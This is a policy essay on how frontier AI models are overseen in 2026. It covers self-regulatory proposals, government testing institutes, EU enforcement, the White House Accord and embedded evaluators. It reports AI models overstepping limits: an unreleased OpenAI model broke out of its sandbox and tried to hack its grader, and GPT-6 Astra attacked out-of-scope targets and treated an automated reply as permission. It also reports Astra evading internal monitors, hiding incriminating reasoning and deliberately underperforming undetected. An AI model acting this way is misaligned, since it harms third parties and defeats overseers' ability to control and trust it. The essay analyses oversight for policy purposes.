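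The White House accord partly fills the gap, because its signatories, including Meta, xAI and Nvidia, promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the accord also allows for its commitments to become law later. But the commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow product improvements. David Robinson, who had recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

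Federal policy was still voluntary and industry-led in late November, according to Tam's *United States*. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious bills in Congress. None had become law, but all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

This weakens one of the arguments for copying FINRA. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, such as industry funding and salaries high enough to hire AI engineers, which he puts at about $1 million a year. He prefers a self-regulatory body because Congress has repeatedly given this combination to self-regulatory organizations but never to a direct regulator. The new bills suggest that at least some members of Congress would rather regulate directly.

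### Where the comparison with brokers breaks down

A FINRA examiner checks whether a broker followed the rules, for example by telling a customer about a fee. The facts may be in dispute, but it is clear what a violation would be. A tester who wants to know whether an AI model can design a dangerous virus has to find the best way of asking it, decide what counts as success, and judge whether a failure shows that the model lacks the ability.

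Repeated trials don't entirely solve this. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts and the testers try 50 times, the chance that they never see it succeed is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

A criminal with access to the model could try thousands of times. The numbers are invented, but they show how an unsafe model can pass a competent test.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make a broader version of this objection in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They argue that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon reach the top of a benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them. Testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the system. Tabassi, who directs an AI program at the Brookings Institution, knows this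 problem from her time in government as chief AI adviser at the US standards institute.

She and her co-authors don't conclude that the country should wait. They want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, and to say openly that early results are provisional. Hassabis's held-out tests and quarterly updates would help too.

The comparison with FINRA works better for auditing processes. An examiner can check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, recorded the results and told the right people about them. Thomas expects most enforcement to work this way, with examiners auditing everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after deployment. But a developer can follow every step and still miss a new capability, and an examiner auditing its process will probably miss it too.

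Frequent test updates also conflict with government approval. Thomas would require the supervisor to approve every new rule. If each quarterly change to a test counts as a new rule, the tests may be out of date by the time they take effect. The body could instead seek approval for one rule requiring developers to pass its current tests, but a court might then question whether the government controls what the private body demands.

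Another difference, Nguyen and colleagues observe, is that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, while an AI body would soon produce a lot of it. If the body held unreleased models from every frontier developer, foreign spies would have good reason to break in. But if it classified too much, its findings would not reach the people who need them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify. A small group with security clearances could use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

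### Who pays, and who trusts the result

Critics of the FINRA model worry most about companies paying for their own oversight. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. Critics make similar complaints about FINRA itself, and a majority of public governors may not be enough if those governors come to share the industry's interests over time.

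Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. Each new independent governor would need approval from a majority of each group. Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of getting one seat per company. The organization would be funded by a charge on providers of computing power, who would pass it on to their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its share.

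Nguyen and colleagues go further by dividing the work. Only money from outside the industry could pay for writing the standards. The companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest organizations would carry out the evaluations. This protects the standards better than Thomas's design, but someone has to find the outside money, and the evaluators would still need the companies to let them in. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want each company to commit funding and access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either.

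Hassabis hopes that an American body will lead to shared international standards. But allied governments may be reluctant to accept the judgments of an industry-funded American body, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. That would give them a say, but it wouldn't make European or Asian regulators accept the results.

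Thomas would not let foreign companies vote on the rules, but he would bar American cloud companies from offering foreign models that don't meet them. The company deploying an open-weight model in the United States would pay for its testing. He admits that a determined individual could still get hold of a foreign model. Kahn adds that these measures would not cover a model that another country built for its own military.

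### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control over that body. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned how much control the agency must keep.

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned the brokerage firm Alpine for breaking its rules and ordered it to stop. Alpine challenged FINRA's constitutionality in federal court. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, FINRA then concluded that Alpine had violated the order and moved to expel it. Under FINRA's expedited procedure, an expulsion took effect immediately, before the SEC could review it.

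In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. It held that Alpine would probably win its nondelegation claim and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. The judges were unanimous about the need for SEC review but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, and the majority left the larger constitutional questions open. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) describes a narrow ruling that still gave future challengers some legal theories to use.

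FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before an expedited expulsion takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of what remained of the case. Alpine and another broker also claimed a right to a jury trial, but she held that they had to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

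The FINRA model has therefore survived so far, but mainly because the SEC has real control. An AI body could meet the same standard if a federal agency approved its rules, heard appeals and could enforce the rules directly. Thomas's proposal includes all three. The body would probably struggle to ban a model on its own, because a ban that took effect before any government review would closely resemble Alpine's expulsion. In an emergency, the agency would have to review the ban within hours or issue the order itself.

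Government control can expose AI oversight to politics. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of supposedly independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. To protect oversight from this pressure, he wants only the private board to be able to dismiss its own members. But the more a board can defy the government, the easier it is to argue that the government has given away its power.

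The planned Standards Authority avoids the constitutional problem by having no government power. Its rules would bind only developers that agreed to them. Thomas suggests a halfway step that wouldn't need Congress. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they cooperate. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to developers that followed the agreed standards.

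### What a 30-day review would miss

Hassabis counts his 30 days back from a model's release. A developer's own employees may start using the model much earlier. Suppose that a model gains a dangerous ability at time $t_0$, the developer releases it at $t_r$, and the standards body receives it $w$ days before that. If the developer shares nothing earlier, the body's detection lag is at least

$$(t_r - t_0) - w, \qquad w \le 30.$$

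If training ends on day 0, employees begin to use the model on day 10, and the public gets it on day 120, the body receives it on day 90 at the earliest. By then the model has been deployed internally for 80 days. It may have helped write the code for its successor, and anyone who broke into the company could have stolen the model. The body never reviews a model that the company decides not to release.

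During internal testing, OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model received conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. One instruction was to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing website, but the model was running in a sandbox that blocked access to the wider internet. Kahn reports that it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox until it could post there. In another case, it looked for a way to hack the software evaluating its answers so that it could see other models' private solutions. OpenAI paused the model and built new safeguards.

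Hassabis's plan would not have triggered a review of that model, because the model had no release date. Even with a review, the problem might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured the risks of agents that work on long tasks, and a new standards body that wrote its first tests in consultation with the developers could easily have missed the same risks.

The pace of development further weakens release-based review. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". A developer's staff may already be working with the next model by the time the body finishes a 30-day review of the current one.

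Several proposals would start the review earlier. Thomas would require models to pass safety evaluations even if only the developer's own staff will use them. Nguyen and colleagues would make access to internal, non-deployed systems a term of the funding agreements. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three bills in Congress, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

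Reviewing models before internal use would be much more intrusive than reviewing them before release. Researchers constantly try out partly trained versions of a model, and a law would have to define which of these experiments count as deployment. Too broad a definition would halt ordinary research while evaluators catch up, and too narrow a one would let a company call months of use an experiment. Standing access avoids some of this, because evaluators can follow a model as it develops without approving every step. But even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

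## What do government testing institutes learn from developers?

The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and the European Commission's AI Office each already oversee several frontier developers. The British and American bodies test models that developers voluntarily provide. The AI Office can demand information and fine companies that break EU law, but it has had those powers only since August 2026.

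### Mandates, budgets and partners

The British institute has no regulatory powers, so it relies on partnerships with developers. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the institute's partners. Microsoft joined them in May 2026. These partnerships don't guarantee that the institute will see the next model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

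The American center opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its tasks, which include helping companies develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden behavior. It took its current name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a presidential order of September 29 directing federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence"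 in place of "artificial intelligence".

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American center has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. The center hired a director in April 2026 but lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more money and attention.

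The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which covers every provider of general-purpose AI models, so a developer can't opt out of oversight by declining a partnership. The office has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It has also opened a whistleblower channel that employees could use to report a possible violation before their employer's leaders acknowledged it.

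| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Government research body without regulatory powers | Part of NIST, with a mandate from the Commerce Department | AI Act |
| Published resources | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Scientific panel of 60 experts |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic and other major developers | All providers of general-purpose models under the Act |
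| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines |

### How a pre-release test works

A voluntary test starts when a developer tells an institute that a model is coming. Neither the British nor the American institute can require this notice, and neither can ask for a model it doesn't know about. The institutes also have to choose which models to test. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

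Developers give the institutes access to their models, sometimes to a version still in development. In November 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute reported on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Governments can also test models jointly, as the British and American institutes did with OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024.

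Some tests involve removing a model's safeguards. A developer may run classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or activity, alongside a model. If the model fails at a hacking task with its classifiers on, testers can't tell whether it lacked the skill or the classifiers stopped it. OpenAI says the British institute disabled the cyber classifiers on one of OpenAI's models to measure its underlying capability. The result shows what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its safeguards, which may be far more than it would do for an ordinary customer.

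The test itself can take a long time. On the British institute's hardest cyber test, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so twelve such runs in a row would take about 21 days. Testers can run many copies at once, but they still have to work out what each one did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right final answer, and that testers will miss the mistake unless they look at every step.

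The institute then reports its findings to the developer, ideally early enough to fix problems before release, though testing may continue after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American center received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The center's staff used this period to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they thought an attacker couldn't exploit the flaws, but they then found a way to combine them with another technique, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A single scan of the finished product would probably have missed this attack.

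Institutes publish their findings as the last step, if at all. The British institute has published dozens of findings, though often only in summary and after the model is on sale. The American center now publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped finding problems or is reporting them only in private.

### What the British institute found in GPT-6 Astra

The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, 2026, and published a report on September 28. The testers gave Astra a security exercise inside a simulation, with some targets in scope and others, including a simulated internet, out of scope. They had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, and no live system was at risk.

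A government testing institute examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. In 29.2% of runs, the model broke them and completed a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software that other people's systems depend on. The rate was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked the simulated internet.

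Astra often asked for permission before breaking the rules. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Testers who saw only the outcome of each run would have known that Astra broke the rules more often, but not that it had asked for permission.

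OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, but it completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol in the British test.

Both results could be right, because a model has little reason to attack anyone during ordinary coding work and many more opportunities during a hacking exercise. But a customer who read only the system card would have expected Astra to be safer in both settings. The best reason to have a second tester is that even an honest company will choose test situations that make sense to its own staff, and outsiders will think of different ones.

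The institute's main caveat is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation. This could have raised or lowered the rate, because a model might take more risks if it treats the scenario as unreal, or behave better if it treats it as a test. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% rate does not estimate how often customers would see one.

The institute found information from earlier incidents valuable in assessing the model. It described detecting failures not seen in any previous model as an "urgent and open technical question". A testing institute can therefore be good at noticing when a known problem has become worse but still miss a new kind of problem.

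A later test surprised the institute. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network for hacking tests) that imitates a well-defended research company. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed.

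Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168. Twelve runs at that price cost about $2,000, a trivial amount even for the American center. Building a test hard enough to distinguish one strong model from the next is much more expensive, and five months is a long time to spend on a test that a new model can make too easy soon after it is ready.

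The Zero Energy result requires the same careful reading as the Astra report. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. But the institute regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have helped the models get further.

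### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the federal government access to their strongest new models for up to 30 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) stresses that this is voluntary but says it could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight.

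The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category defined by a classified benchmarking process. It gave agencies including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST 60 days to set the threshold. According to SentiSense's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Access to Frontier Models Before Release*, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to train for, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is too high or whether the government applies it equally to every company.

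Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days end. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says they end at the model's broader release, but Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* says they end when the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", a selected group of early users. The public usually gets the model after those partners do. If the partners got it 20 days before the public, the government could get it 50 days before the public. That is better than Hassabis's proposal, though it still wouldn't cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

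The order gives the reviewing role to the federal government in general. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessment may build on evaluations by the center at NIST, which already has voluntary agreements with major developers. The firm also describes requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protection. These should make companies more willing to hand over a model, and they give security agencies a larger part in a process once run mainly by a standards institute.

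Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats doesn't require a license or government approval for any model. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, attributes the change to reported calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn has since asked what government testing is for if the administration also encourages the largest companies to test themselves and hire their own evaluators.

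### What the EU can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request technical documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reports that the most advanced providers must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

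*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. In the first, on safety and security, the office asked about independent external evaluations, protection against human and AI-related threats, and monitoring after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data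 nor taken part in informal talks, asking how they complied with copyright rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but didn't say which companies had received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came within weeks after widely publicized security incidents at several large AI labs. The questions about monitoring and external evaluation are consistent with that timing. But they cover how a company manages its models, and a company could answer all of them accurately without telling the office that its newest model had gained a new ability.

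Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems (products built on a model), a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the office can fine it for a false or misleading reply. A request by formal decision is stricter. For models, according to Mondaq, the office must set a deadline in any request and warn of fines for incomplete or false answers. If the information is still insufficient, the office may evaluate the model.

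This sequence takes time because the office has to write the questions, wait for the deadline and read the replies before it can show that it needs more. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but to use that power early, the office would need some reason to suspect an unreleased model. In August it requested information, not a model to test.

### Access by permission and access by law

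Voluntary access can show testers more of a company's internal workings than a request for documents can. The British institute has tested attacks on developers' internal monitors, the systems that watch a company's own AI agents for misbehavior. Developers have little reason to allow this unless they trust the testers and expect to learn something. Good elicitation also depends on practical help from a company's engineers, such as advice on which tools suit a new model, and this help is much harder to require by law than access to the model.

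The British institute's experience in September 2026 shows the weakness of voluntary access. Mythos 5.1, launched on September 1, was the first Anthropic model that the institute didn't get to test before release. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, says the White House's request to withhold new models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

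A rule that American agencies review models first doesn't necessarily exclude the British, but if the American review lasts until launch day, the British can only test a model that is already on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further than Politico's sources and says that the Trump administration had "blocked" access. Britain's AI minister announced on October 12 that testing had resumed, and by then the institute was working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

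The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of both the developer and the developer's home government. If a British law compelled access, the institute would no longer need the developer's goodwill, but an American company might face conflicting orders from the British and American governments. The AI Office could run into the same conflict, although the size of the European market gives companies a strong reason to comply.

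Voluntary testers may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings if the company could refuse them access to its next model. The Astra report is some evidence against this worry, since it was unflattering and came out less than a month after the launch. The AI Office has less need to stay on good terms with the companies it investigates. Its questions about external evaluations suggest that a regulator could combine voluntary testing with regulation by demanding the findings a developer received from a voluntary tester.

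Government institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission or any legal power to compel access. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download it as soon as the testers can.

### Which developer practices have fallen behind

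In its October 12 statement on best practice, the AI Security Institute set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it plans to develop them with the industry. Its test results from the preceding weeks suggest that containment and monitoring practices lag behind the models' capabilities. In the Astra report, the institute said that sandboxing and monitoring might be necessary to prevent harm, but that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

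OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to try. A government institute that relies on reading a model's reasoning would face the same difficulty, and could conclude that a model lacks an ability it is hiding.

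The British institute has had to improve its own containment too, after agents in its cyber tests took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations over the summer. On October 1 it described recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. Companies will want that work finished before they hand over stronger models with the safeguards switched off.

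## What do outside auditors and evaluators see inside the companies?

Government institutes mostly work with models that developers choose to give them. Private auditors and evaluators can sometimes see much more, depending on which of three jobs they are doing.

An outside evaluator's most familiar job is to give a model tasks, with or without its safeguards, and measure how well it does. This can reveal a capability change if the evaluator has the right version of the model, elicits its abilities well and thinks to test for the new ability. But an evaluator who receives only the version meant for customers learns nothing about a stronger model that the company keeps for its own staff.

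Outside auditors can also audit a company's controls, which means checking whether it does what it said it would do. Like a FINRA examination, this can show that a company skipped a promised test, but it will rarely reveal a model's ability that the company itself missed.

Embedded evaluators do the third job, continuous evaluation from inside the company. They can read test results for unreleased models, follow a model through training and ask researchers what has surprised them lately. They may learn of a capability change from someone at the company who has already noticed it, without running any tests themselves.

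Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders need this inside access. It points out that a model with unintended goals could tamper with its successor during internal deployment. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. Apollo says the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds whoever does the evaluating.

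### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, though Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on the first deadlines.

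| Layer | What each company promised | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
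| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The Accord leaves noticing capability changes to the companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company's internal controls are supposed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models, alignment being how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The outside auditor only assesses whether those controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could satisfy the Accord just by reading the procedures and interviewing the people who wrote them. A more ambitious auditor could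 test the controls directly, for example by giving the company's testers a model with a hidden ability and seeing whether they find it.

Each company is supposed to hire its auditor by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for its controls are due. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no settled standards to audit against. The standards are also internal to each company, so one company's minimum may be much lower than another's.

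National Law Review lists other omissions. The Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods an auditor should use, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. The December milestones add dates but don't address any of these omissions.

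Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. For example, one evaluator might review controls it helped to design, while another might agree to a scope so narrow that a favorable report doesn't cover the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from strict rules on who may do this work. But the loopholes she describes are real, and closing them would not require anyone to hire her company.

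The Accord doesn't create a pooled oversight body either. It has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company picks its own auditor. If six companies hire six auditors, and each auditor reports only to its client's board, nobody can compare the results. The companies have promised to hold meetings on standards, which could make their audits more alike. But pooled oversight would require the same auditors to serve several companies under contracts that let them combine what they learn.

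### The embedded team at Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his essay of September 12, 2026. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. Anthropic said it aimed to have evaluators understand its systems as well as the company does.

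Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These conversations may be more valuable than the hardware, because they give the evaluators access to what staff know but haven't written down.

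The METR team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Evaluators who don't know the architecture might see that a new model is much better than the last one but not fully understand why. The exception for privileged information could become important if a company started discussing its most alarming test results mainly through its lawyers.

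Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, which it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
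- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have access like an employee's and similar publication rights. METR was the only one at this level in October.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

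METR negotiated its terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic accepted much of this, but no law requires it to offer the same terms next year, or requires other developers to offer them at all.

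Publication rights also don't settle whom an evaluator may warn in an emergency. An evaluator who learns that an unreleased model can break into power stations needs permission to call a government agency that day, not just a right to publish a report several weeks later. The METR team works under binding confidentiality agreements. Unless those agreements allow urgent warnings, the team would have to call Anthropic first.

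Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that some developers have published principles for third-party assessments since making their commitments, and links to OpenAI's. But it warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo would organize the work around safety claims that developers make and evaluators try to verify or disprove. For instance, a company might claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its models. This approach gives evaluators something definite to check but is less suited to discovering an ability that nobody has thought to make a claim about, so an embedded team would also need time for open-ended investigation.

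### What METR learned from Anthropic's internal data

The best evidence on what inside access can reveal comes from a project that Anthropic and METR started before Amodei made his promise. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR researchers worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says this project was separate from the embedded evaluators. He lists what METR saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's estimates of its progress, and interviews with its researchers.

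METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain and thought the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

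Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but it shows what outsiders miss when they see only released models.

Inside access also gave METR a lot of weak evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

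METR gives several reasons why its main estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But the estimate will soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project.

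Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided what to redact on the basis of it.

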